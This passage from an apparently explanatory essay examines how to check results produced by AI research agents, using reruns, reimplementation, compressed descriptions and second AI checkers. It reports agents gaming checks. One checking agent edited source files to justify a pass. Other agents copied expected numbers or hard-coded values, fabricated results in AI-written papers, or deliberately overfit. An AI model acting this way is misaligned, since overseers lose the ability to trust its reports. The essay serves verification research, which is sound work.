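Omitting four runs could greatly change the result of the loss-function study. Suppose the agent planned 12 seeds for each loss function. All 12 runs with the standard loss function finish, averaging 81.0%. Eight runs with the new one finish and average 83.0%, but the agent stops the other four early because they look poor. If those four would have reached 79.0%, the average over all 12 is (8 × 83.0 + 4 × 79.0) / 12, or about 81.7%. The gain is then about 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 when the four runs are left out.

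Waks and Glocker also argue that no reviewer who sees only the outputs can reliably detect such gaps. Suppose two studies deliver identical files reporting 20 runs, but the first was planned to have 20 runs and the second 24, so only the first is complete. A reviewer who follows a fixed rule will give both the same verdict and be wrong about one. Guessing does no better on average. A reviewer who answers "complete" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* for the first study and 1 − *p* for the second, which averages to one half whatever the value of *p*. A more capable reviewer would have the same problem because the files don't show how many runs were planned, so the best answer may be to decline to decide.

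To illustrate the argument, Waks and Glocker wrote eight pairs of study packages, each with a sound version and a version with one planted fault. They showed the packages one at a time, without the approved contracts, to 18 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain.

| Planted fault | Models that reported a defect, out of 18 |
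|---|---|
| Hashes of the approved and executed configurations differ | 18 |
| Compared methods have unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim about outside data with only internal evidence | 17 |
| Incomplete set of files for rebuilding the study | 17 |
| Executed work differs from the approved work | 16 |
| A result file's hash differs from the recorded one | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split | 2 |
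| Required file of metrics missing | 1 |

At least 16 of the 18 models caught each fault that left a visible contradiction in the package, but almost none reported the two faults where something was missing. In the 40 faulty cases where models did not report the defect, they abstained in 32 and gave no usable answer in eight, so no model called a faulty package clean. The models abstained on 63 of the 144 sound cases and raised only one false alarm.

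A simple program that compared each study with its contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Waks and Glocker caution that this doesn't show the program is the better checker, since it had the approved plan and a rule written for each fault, and the models had neither. The researchers also wrote the studies and the faults themselves, and the 18 models all read the same eight pairs, so the 144 readings aren't independent tests. They haven't yet given the program and the models the same information, which would show which is the better checker.

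The instructions may also explain part of the result. The prompt listed a missing metrics file among the defects to look for, but it also included instructions not to treat absence of evidence as evidence of a defect and to abstain when unsure. A model that followed those instructions would have abstained on exactly the two faults that almost no model reported.

Waks and Glocker argue that the contract should fix the rules for adapting the plan without fixing the course of the research. This is their reply to the objection that a plan shouldn't be fixed in advance because good research changes direction as results come in. The contract can state which settings the agent may search, when it may stop a run and how it may add new ones. To go beyond those rules, the agent must ask for a new approval or label the work exploratory and make a weaker claim.

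Most of these tools are still prototypes. In one test, the system refused 11 of 14 unauthorized actions, and the test never reached the other three. Another test checked the run accounting on a study with only four planned runs and two retries. The scheme depends on getting evidence about what ran through a channel that the agent can't rewrite, so it needs a protected recorder as well as a contract.

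An agent that earns credit for claims that satisfy their contracts could game the system by proposing narrow studies that are trivial to complete. Waks and Glocker want to test for this by giving agents a demanding task and measuring the scientific value of the work separately from whether it passed. An operator could also run the same study several times, each with its own contract and intact log, and publish only the most flattering run. An outsider would need a list of every contract the operator had registered to detect this.

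## What does rerunning the agent's own code establish?

A protected log can show that 83.0% came from a planned run, but the number still depends on code that only the agent has executed, and a rerun tests that code.

PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, is an early example of this check in agent evaluation. Starace and colleagues ran each agent's script for up to 12 hours on a fresh virtual machine. A grading model then judged the results using the script, its log and the files the run had created or changed, which let it distinguish new results from numbers the agent had saved earlier.

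The scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which is very short for machine-learning experiments. The best agent scored only 21.0%, so many scripts probably attempted only part of the work. Reading the code was a poor substitute for running it. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, the grader read the code without running it, and one model's scores there correlated only weakly with its scores on the full version (0.48, where 1 is perfect).

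### How to do a rerun

In the invented study of the loss function, the checker copies only the snapshot onto a clean machine, then recomputes the hashes to confirm that the code, data and list of software versions are the ones the agent registered. The script will fail if it needs anything outside the snapshot, such as a library the agent installed by hand.

The checker then deletes all cached outputs, including saved classifiers, result files and figures. Many research scripts load an earlier result, if one exists, to save time, so a script could output 83.0% in seconds without training anything. An agent doing the check could also copy the answer from old outputs. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 tasks at the hardest level of *CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents rerun the code of published papers. One type they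 looked for was an answer already present in the supplied files.

The script should regenerate every table in the paper, including the baseline's 81.0%. Finally, the checker compares the new numbers with the reported ones, using a tolerance fixed before the run, because someone who sets it afterwards can call 82.4% either a match or a failure.

The checker has to leave the code unchanged or record every repair. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report that their checking agent sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. They then restricted its file access and used version control to monitor changes.

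### Why honest reruns give different numbers

Accuracy varies from seed to seed, but hardware can affect it even when the seed is the same. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added affects the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Training builds each update on the previous one, so these differences can grow until the classifier labels a few pictures differently.

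Software causes larger differences. A new library version may change a default setting or how the library resizes images. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) also lists undocumented dependencies and differences between operating systems among the reasons reruns fail.

The right tolerance depends on what the checker keeps the same. If the seed, hardware and library versions match, and the software runs in a deterministic mode, the rerun should return exactly 83.0%. On a different graphics processor, a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point might be reasonable.

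With a new seed, the tolerance has to be much wider. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.9, or about 1.3 points. If the original result was reported honestly, about 95% of reruns would fall within 2.5 points of it. The claimed gain is only 2.0 points, so one run with a new seed can't show whether the gain is real.

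### Finding where two runs diverge

When a rerun falls outside the tolerance, the provenance records of the two runs can help explain why. *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (Missier, Woodman and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called PDIFF that starts from the two final outputs and works backwards through both records. It compares the hashes of each pair of intermediate files and the name and version of each pair of processing steps, and lists every mismatch. If one run contains an extra step, the program searches further back for the nearest step that both runs share and continues from there.

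Suppose a rerun of the loss-function study returns 80.2% instead of 83.0%. The records, with invented hashes and version numbers, might look like this.

| Item | Original run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test pictures | 5be1 | 5be1 |
| Training script | c903 | c903 |
| Version of the picture library | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Pictures after resizing | 77d0 | 1f4a |
| Trained classifier | 08ce | b662 |
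| Test accuracy | 83.0% | 80.2% |

The original pictures are identical, but the resized ones differ, so the runs first diverge at the resizing step. The new library version is the likely cause. The checker can test this by installing version 2.4 and running the script again.

*TRACEs* (2026) examined eight runs of a workflow that looks for genetic variants in *E. coli*. Each run found between 4 and 790 variants. The provenance records showed that every run used the same workflow, software and reference genome, and that the counts differed because the input data did.

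Hashes are too strict for some files. Two classifiers can be equivalent without being identical byte for byte, so comparing hashes may show a divergence at the training step of every rerun on new hardware. For stored data such as final outputs, Missier and colleagues use comparison methods suited to the type of data. These methods give a similarity between 0 and 1, and a difference is reported only when it is significant.

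### Rerunning the best of 40 seeds

An exact match can also mislead if the new loss function is useless and the 83.0% is only the best of 40 seeds. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the best of *n* draws is expected to exceed the average by this many standard deviations:

E(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at *z* and Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw falls below *z*. The formula adds up the cases in which one draw lands at *z* and the other *n* − 1 all fall below it. With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the best of 40 runs gains about 2.16 × 0.9, or 1.9 points, on average. Ten runs would already gain 1.4 points, and a hundred would gain 2.3.

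A rerun with the winning seed repeats the same luck and returns 83.0% again. Fresh seeds return about 81%.

The checker needs several fresh runs. Suppose the checker decides in advance to accept the gain if the new accuracy is at least 82.0%, halfway between the two figures. With one fresh run, the checker would falsely confirm the useless method about 13% of the time, and would falsely refute a sound method with a true accuracy of 83.0% equally often. Averaging four fresh runs halves the standard deviation to 0.45 points and reduces both error rates to about 1.3%.

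Rerunning the code with new random seeds removes only the advantage of a lucky seed. If the agent also chose its learning rate by test accuracy, that rate may happen to suit those 10,000 test images, and that advantage would remain in the reruns.

### What a rerun repeats

The table shows what the checker would see for different faults in the loss-function study.

| Fault behind the 83.0% | Rerun with the same seed | Rerun with fresh seeds |
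|---|---|---|
| No run produced it, or it came from older code | Another number, or a crash | Another number, or a crash |
| Best of 40 seeds | 83.0% | About 81% |
| Test labels leaked into training | 83.0% | About 83% |
| Poorly tuned baseline | 83.0% against 81.0% | About 83% against 81% |
| Wrong metric | 83.0% | About 83% |
| Script prints a fixed number | 83.0% | 83.0% |

Rerunning the code is a good way to expose invented and stale numbers, such as those in a table the agent forgot to update after fixing a bug. But a rerun repeats any faults in the code itself, even on a clean machine. For example, the script might load test pictures into the training set, count an answer as correct whenever the true category is among the classifier's top two guesses, or leave the baseline's learning rate untuned. Someone has to read the code to find these faults.

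### Reruns of papers written by AI

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. The agent lists the numerical results and figures in each paper, then searches the code and stored logs for contradictions. It runs an experiment only if reading the code and logs hasn't settled the claim.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% |
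| Unverifiable, because code or evidence is missing | 28.8% |
| Experiment differs from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result differs from the logs or the rerun | 3.0% |
| Data differ from the paper | 1.4% |

Chen and colleagues call the last three verdicts "fabrication", but those verdicts include mismatches caused by ordinary bugs. Their share of claims ranged from 0.4% for FARS, a research system from 2026, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent, from 2025.

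Reading the existing files exposed most of the wrong results. Of the 206 results that differed, 86% conflicted with logs or other files already in the repository, and only 10% (about 21) conflicted with the results of a rerun.

For 1,174 other claims, the code ran a different experiment from the one in the paper, and in 45% of those cases it used simulated or hard-coded values instead of running part of the experiment. One script set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported 85.5 ± 4.5%. Rerunning that script would give a believable number near 85%, with realistic variation between seeds.

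FabScore rarely raises false alarms when it runs on Claude Code. Human experts reviewed its findings on 30 papers and confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it reported, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody measured its recall, but a comparison in the same study suggests that it misses many fabrications. When the researchers replaced Claude Code with Codex, another coding agent, the experts confirmed 270 fabrications in the same papers and rejected 67 findings as false alarms. If the two agents counted claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications, and the true fabrication rate is probably higher than 21.2%.

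Bai and colleagues measured what running the code adds to a review. Their system, MechEvalAgent, checks work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. It uses a checklist of pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the code runs and whether rerunning it gives the reported results. The team tested it on 20 projects by a research agent and 10 by people.

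MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the answers. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 that they missed. Two other versions were tested, one that could read only the report and one that could read every file but couldn't run the code. They agreed with the experts on about 45% of the answers on average, partly because they gave too many projects failing marks.

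The three experts co-authored the study. Only one expert assessed each project, so we don't know how often two would have agreed. Some of the disagreements were minor, such as MechEvalAgent marking repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts didn't.

One problem that the experts missed was more serious. A research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but its code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. MechEvalAgent exposed the discrepancy because it followed the stated instructions and used the full dataset, obtaining 0.72. This is closer to writing new code from the description than to rerunning the agent's code unchanged, which would presumably have returned 0.66 again.

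### Can agents carry out the reruns?

Agents have become good at running other people's code. At the hardest level of CORE-Bench, they receive a paper's code, data and basic documentation, but no instructions for running the code. In 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported a score of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That December, the benchmark's organisers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that a newer model in a different agent program had effectively solved the benchmark, after they corrected some grading errors.

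Nadgir and colleagues then corrected 15 faulty tasks, dealt with the shortcuts and added new tasks. The top agents' accuracy was still close to 100%. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, solved all 39 tasks, and several others scored 97.4%. Agents also did well on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

The program around the model still matters a lot. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in one program and 51.3% in another. In repeated tests, five agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a checker can't use it to decide which reruns need a second look.

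CORE-Bench also overstates how well agents would do on unfamiliar work. Its tasks come from papers whose code is known to run, and the agents can see the papers' titles and authors. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on the benchmark's 28 social-science papers, and both scored 100%. After the researchers removed identifying details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have recalled or looked up some of the answers instead of computing them.

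SocSci-Repro-Bench has 221 tasks from 54 social-science papers, with the identifying details removed. It includes only results that came out identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing, so that the agents' mistakes can be separated from faults in the papers' code. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code repaired missing libraries and broken file paths in every case, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks.

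A paper counted as reproduced only if the agent got all of the paper's tasks right. Claude Code did this for 78.0% of papers and Codex for 35.8%. At those rates, an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against the paper.

The ten impossible tasks tested for the opposite error. The correct answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. The researchers ran each task three times under three conditions.

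| What the agent received | Claude Code correct | Codex correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, with instructions to seek results close to the paper's | 70% | 60% |

When Claude Code had access to the paper, it gave an answer in 11 of 30 attempts where it should have reported that the materials were insufficient. The researchers found that agents tended to take the expected numbers from the paper, so a result could appear to be confirmed even though the dataset needed to check it was missing.

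Alizadeh and colleagues attribute a further loss of accuracy to the instructions to seek agreement, but their results support this only for Codex. Claude Code did slightly better with those instructions than with the paper alone, though ten tasks are too few to conclude much from the difference. For both agents, it is safer to withhold the paper's results during the rerun and have a separate program compare the numbers afterwards.

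## What does reimplementing the method from its description add?

A leak, a bug or an undescribed step in the agent's code will raise the accuracy in every rerun, even with fresh seeds. A reimplementation is written from the description instead of that code, so a gain that depends on one of these problems should disappear, and the new program's accuracy should be about 81%.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) calls reimplementing a method from its description *independent reproducibility* and argues that a paper isn't scientifically complete without it. Raff tried to implement 255 papers without looking at any released code, because differences between the code and the paper could have biased the attempt.

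Writing new code for a method can expose a choice made in the original code, as a dispute over a text classifier shows. The classifier uses the file compressor gzip to find the two training texts most similar to a new text, and gives the new text their label. When the two labels differ, the original code counts the answer as correct if either label is right. New code that picks one of the two at random will usually get a lower accuracy. Some critics called the original rule unfair to competing methods. The blogger bazingagin, who co-wrote the paper, replies that the rule isn't a bug and that Appendix C documents it. Following the appendix would reproduce the higher accuracy, but a checker who missed it might wrongly suspect an error.

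Incomplete descriptions are the main difficulty with this check. *Position* (2026), which argues for making research easier to verify, notes that page limits leave some details only in the code, and that the code sometimes differs from the paper's description. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) found such a mismatch for MMD-FUSE, a statistical test. The MMD-FUSE paper states a value for a setting called the temperature, but the released code doesn't use it. A rerun and a reimplementation could therefore give different results even if neither checker made a mistake.

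### Rerun and reimplementation compared

The table applies both checks to the six kinds of gaming in the loss-function study. Where the fault produced the whole gain, the new loss function brings no improvement, and a run without the fault gives about 81%.

| How the 83.0% came about | Rerun of the agent's code | Reimplementation from the description |
|---|---|---|
| No run produced it | Another number, or a crash | About 81% |
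| Test labels leaked into training | About 83% | About 81%, if the new code separates the data correctly |
| Best of 40 seeds | 83.0% with the same seed, about 81% with fresh ones | About 81% |
| Poorly tuned baseline | 83.0% against 81.0% | About 83% against 81%, or against 82.8% if the checker also tunes the baseline |
| Code doesn't match the paper | About 83% | About 81%, if the undescribed part produced the gain |
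| Claim broader than the evidence | 83.0% | About 83% |

Reimplementation is most useful for finding leaks and code that doesn't match the paper. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which classifies inconsistencies between agent-written papers and their code, includes cases where a component runs but its main steps differ from the description. A rerun won't expose the mismatch because the component still runs, but a new program built from the description won't reproduce it.

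Rerunning the agent's own code gives better evidence than reimplementing the method when a paper reports a number that no run produced. If the paper reports 83.0% and the agent's code returns 80.6%, the reported figure is wrong for that code, even if the description omitted details. The checker who gets 80.6% from new code still has to rule out having misunderstood the description.

A result that depended on a lucky random seed rarely reappears in a reimplementation, even when the description gives the seed. The new program will probably draw its random numbers in a different order, so the same seed produces a different training run. The checker still needs several runs, as when rerunning the original code.

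Whether a reimplementation exposes a poorly tuned baseline depends on how literally the checker follows the description. If the description specifies the default learning rate for the standard loss function, a faithful reimplementation repeats the unfair comparison. To make the comparison fair, the checker has to depart from the description and give both loss functions the same number of tuning trials.

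The two checks are more informative together. If the rerun returns 83.0% and the reimplementation 81%, the gain depends on something in the code that the description doesn't mention, or the checker has made a mistake. The undescribed part could be a leak or a legitimate detail, such as a schedule that lowers the learning rate during training. Someone then has to compare the two programs to find the cause.

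### What the new program still shares with the old one

A new program can inherit a fault from anything it shares with the old one. In one dataset from the gzip study, the test texts were the same as the training texts, presumably because of a bug in a public program for loading the data. A checker who wrote a new classifier but used the same loader would have the same leak. For the loss-function study, the checker should start from the original pictures and make a new split, or at least compare the files in the training and test folders.

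Two programmers can also make the same mistake independently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot-control models, checked some of its statistics with a second implementation that shared no code with the first. The paper notes that agreement between the two rules out an arithmetic slip but not an error common to both.

The checker must also show that whoever wrote the new program hadn't seen the old one. Software companies call this separation a *clean room*. Low similarity between the two programs is weak evidence of it. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), two similarity measures failed to reveal that an agent had the original code when it wrote the new version. Only the prompts, logs and workspace contents showed this. Even a complete record of the session can't establish whether the original code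 was in the model's training data.

### Replacing the code one function at a time

A checker can also replace part of the code and keep the rest. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, AutoExperiment, that tests this in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took the code of four machine-learning papers and identified 85 functions that the experiments needed, averaging 26 lines each. For each task, they deleted the contents of one to five functions. The agent received the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passed if every result was within 5% of what the original code returned.

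With one function missing, the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing, it passed 9.6%, and with five, most agents' pass rates were close to zero. If the agent had an independent 36.5% chance with each function, it would get two right 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time, so much of the decline may come from having more functions to get wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and $1, so the rates are out of date. But the gap between running code and rebuilding a method persisted in *RECLAIM* (2026), where one agent reproduced 41% of papers when it could run the original code and 12% when it had to rebuild the method.

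Kim and colleagues also tested agents without the paper. With one function missing, an agent running on GPT-4o passed 34.1% of the tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it. The surrounding code often contained enough information to write the missing function, and agents tended to imitate its style. With four functions missing, the agent without the paper failed every task.

A function written to fit the old program may carry over that program's assumptions. For example, in the loss-function study, an agent replacing only the data-loading function might see that the rest of the code expects 1,050 extra training pictures and supply them.

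Partial replacement could still help locate a fault after a full reimplementation has failed. The checker would put the independently written functions into the old program one at a time. If accuracy fell from 83% to 81% when the new data-loading function replaced the old one, the old one would probably contain the leak or undescribed step. Kim and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure agents' abilities and didn't test this use.

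### Forty-eight papers without their code

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested full reimplementation on 48 papers in economics and political science. People had already rerun the original code for all 48 and obtained the published results. This made failures easier to interpret, because a wrong number in the original paper was an unlikely cause, but such papers aren't typical. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, checked 143 papers with available data and rated only 53.6% of them precisely reproducible.

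A language model first extracted a description of each paper's data and methods, leaving out the results. It also copied the tables and blanked every number. The reimplementing agent received this description, the empty tables and the least processed version of the data. For each table, it had to write a Python program that filled in the cells. None of the original programs was written mainly in Python, which made it harder for the agent to reuse code it remembered.

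The researchers hid the results because, in early versions of the test, agents that could see them often copied them. The original code and paper were still on the same machine, outside the agent's permitted folder, so a program searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and a language model reviewed each run for violations. The researchers inspected the suspicious runs and repeated any in which information had leaked. They also looked for numbers typed directly into the agents' programs, and found that the 42 runs with signs of this scored no better than the 293 runs without such signs.

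The published tables contain 5,149 regression coefficients, each of which estimates how one variable changes with another. Across seven combinations of model and agent program, 75% to 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, also came within 1.96 standard errors of the original for more than 80% of the coefficients it produced.

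Both measures are lenient. They leave out coefficients that the agent failed to produce, about 14% for the best combination. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples, but the agents were using the same data, so a correct program should return almost exactly the same coefficient. Under the 1.96 rule, a reproduced value of zero counts as agreeing with any original that isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. On a stricter scale, where the top grade required an average close to "within 2%", no combination earned that grade on more than about a fifth of the papers.

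Results also varied when the same agent tried again. Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents reproduce 20 papers three times each. In 25% to 32% of the comparisons between attempts, the results differed by more than 1.96 standard errors, although the overall grades for most tables changed little. The result of a single reimplementation may therefore reflect the choices the agent made in that attempt.

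### Whose mistake was it?

When a table was reproduced poorly, another agent compared the original code, the paper, the extracted description and the new program to find the cause. It most often traced the problem to the original paper, which had described the analysis vaguely or contradicted its own code. The second most common cause it found was mistakes by the reimplementing agent. Other failures came from missing data or from errors in extracting the description.

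Some of the vague passages concerned small details, such as how one paper's data encoded political parties. One agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, and another correctly chose 200. Better agents had fewer failures attributed to vague papers because they guessed the missing details correctly more often.

The causes assigned to the discrepancies are uncertain. People who reviewed 53 of the reported discrepancies confirmed that 49 were meaningful, but agreed with the stated cause in only 33 of those. They were unsure about the cause in ten and rejected it in six. Two of the researchers separately judged the same 27 discrepancies and agreed on the cause in only 13, mostly because one of them chose "unsure" more often. In a separate comparison of 334 discrepancies, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the reimplementing agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%.

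The original code for all 48 papers gave the published results, so the study mainly shows how often a reimplementation fails to recover a result that a rerun would confirm. It provides little evidence of how often a reimplementation would catch a leak or an undescribed step, because the researchers didn't plant any.

Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authority on what researchers did and that the paper should explain why. Raff's standard is stricter, because a paper fails it if nobody can obtain the result without the original code. I expect Raff's standard to catch more when checking research agents. If an agent claims that a loss function raises accuracy, the claim is unsupported if the gain needs a step that nobody has described. But failing the standard isn't evidence of gaming. The checker can ask the agent for the missing detail and try again, recording each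 question so that the agent can't give the checker the answer unnoticed.

### A description of 32 tokens

The length of the description can be part of the test, because a very short one has room for the main ideas but not for choices that happen to suit one validation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) built a check on this principle in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They wanted to know why machine-learning researchers can reuse the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting (tuning a model to the quirks of particular examples). Their explanation is that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words.

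The experiment gives three roles to separate instances of Claude Opus:

1. The *explorer* repeatedly changes a training program, trains a model and receives its score on the validation data. It can't see the validation examples. Each new best score is a checkpoint.
2. The *compressor* reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the prompt is final, one agent can check it against the code for missing details, and another can write a trial program from it to expose ambiguities.
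3. The *reproducer* starts afresh with only the prompt, the training data and some starter code. It trains a model without searching over seeds or settings. A separate program then scores the model on the validation data and on *holdout data*, which no agent has seen.

A prompt for an image classifier might specify the type of network, the width of its layers, the learning rate and the number of images per training step. The reproducer can get information about the validation data only through this prompt.

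### Why a short prompt limits overfitting

Let R(h) be the true error rate of a model *h* on all the examples it might meet, and R̂(h) its error rate on *n* validation examples. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

Pr(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The reproducer's model doesn't quite meet this condition, because the explorer used validation scores to find the method in the prompt. But there are at most V^(B+1) possible prompts of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of size V. Once the training data and the reproducer's random choices are fixed, each prompt leads to one particular model, whatever the validation data contain, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of these models separately.

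The *union bound* says that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. The chance that any of the models has a gap larger than ε is therefore at most

V^(B+1) × 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for the reproducer's model is no larger than

ε = √( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

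A shorter prompt or a larger validation set makes the bound tighter, but in practice it is loose. With a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 19.6 percentage points. Certifying accuracy to within 2 points would take about 480,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues explain that the formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although most strings are nonsense. If the compressor chose from a list of 2^40 sensible prompts fixed in advance, the same calculation would give 5.6 points.

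The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. If that model matches the explorer's, the match is evidence that the explorer's method is sound, but the formula doesn't guarantee the explorer's score.

### What the reproducers recovered

Bertran and colleagues ran the experiment on eight datasets, including census records, pictures and text. The reproducer passed if its validation result was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. It passed at 38 of 41 checkpoints with 32-token prompts, and at the same number with 64-token prompts. The three failures came from two picture datasets, where the prompts left out details that mattered.

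For one language model, the researchers shortened the prompt further. The explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, but reproducers matched its performance with a prompt of only 16 tokens. Performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, when the prompt no longer included the batch size and some details of the network.

The 5% tolerance is too wide for many research claims. If the explorer reports 83.0%, a reproducer passes with anything above about 79%, so the useless loss function in the example would pass at 81%. Reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 79.2% on the census data and 91.1% on a set of film reviews. In a companion experiment, where the explorer learned only whether each model beat the previous best, the final models scored 81.9% and 94.3%. Reproducers with a blank prompt would probably have passed against those models. Bertran and colleagues stress that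 these reproducers didn't match the later checkpoints, which suggests that the prompts conveyed something useful. But a checker could detect this only with a tolerance smaller than the claimed gain.

### Explorers that overfit on purpose

To test whether the check catches overfitting, the researchers told explorers that their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy, and let them read the validation examples and labels. For some datasets, they also made overfitting easier by adding wrong labels or shrinking the validation set, in one image dataset from 5,000 images to 200. The explorers then trained on the validation data.

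The researchers counted 38 of the 102 checkpoints as overfitted because their validation results were more than 10% better than their holdout results, again in relative terms. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 and at 6 of the other 64, so the check caught every overfitted checkpoint and flagged 9% of the rest. Some of those six may also have been overfitted, with gaps too small to meet the 10% threshold.

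The check was almost certain to catch these explorers' cheating, because their advantage came from training on the validation examples. The reproducer didn't have those examples and was told to ignore any part of the method that used them. The experiment doesn't show how well the check detects milder overfitting. In the loss-function study, the gap between 83.0% and a true accuracy of 81.0% is a relative difference of about 2.5%, too small to count as overfitting or to trigger a flag.

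Memorisation is another limit. Most of the datasets are public, so Claude may have seen some of the validation examples during training. Information could then reach the reproducer without passing through the prompt, and the bound would no longer hold. Bertran and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did worse when the prompt became too short. Reproducers also passed at all four checkpoints on the gene-expression dataset, which is some further evidence against memorisation because the researchers generated that dataset artificially. They acknowledge that the concern remains for public data, and suggest repeating the test on data collected after the model's training ended.

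## Can a second AI agent serve as an independent check?

The explorer and the reproducer in Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiment were instances of the same model, so they might make the same mistakes. Two checkers are *independent* if one is no more likely to miss a fault when the other has missed it.

### What independence requires

The checker needs its own context and workspace. Suppose the first agent in the loss-function study wrote in its notes that a folder of 1,050 pictures holds extra training data, when it holds test pictures. A checker that reads the notes will probably load the same folder, get the same 83% and confirm the result without checking what the folder contains. In a shared workspace, the checker's script might also load the first agent's saved classifier instead of training a new one.

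The checker shouldn't see the number it is trying to reproduce, because it might copy that number instead of doing the work. Kohler and colleagues blanked the published results for this reason. Seeing the number can also bias a checker that does do the work. If the target is 83% and the checker gets 81%, it will look for a bug in its own code, and may keep changing settings until it gets 83%. If it gets 83% the first time, it has no reason to look for a bug.

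Nothing in the checker's instructions, its training or the way an operator uses it should push it to agree with the original study. If a checker wrongly passes a faulty study 20% of the time, an operator who runs it five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass, assuming the runs are independent. Rewarding the checker for every fault it reports would encourage false alarms, so it's safer to reward correct verdicts on studies whose faults are already known.

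Finally, the checker should preferably come from a different model family. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may make the same wrong assumption, such as that a public dataset contains no duplicates. Using a different family is easy but doesn't guarantee an independent check, because models from different developers also share many errors.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

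Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults, and a fault counts as caught if either reports it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults go uncaught. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% go uncaught, and the second checker adds nothing.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. For two checkers with the same miss rate *p*, the share of faults that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p),

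where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the checkers are independent and 1 when they miss the same faults. The table gives the result for two miss rates.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% |

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, adding the second checker still halves the number of missed errors. But the combined miss rate is 2.6 times what it would be if the checkers were independent, and for the better checkers it is almost nine times. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore underestimates the combined rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good.

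A second checker can also add false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly flag 10% of sound studies, together they will flag 19% when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors are identical.

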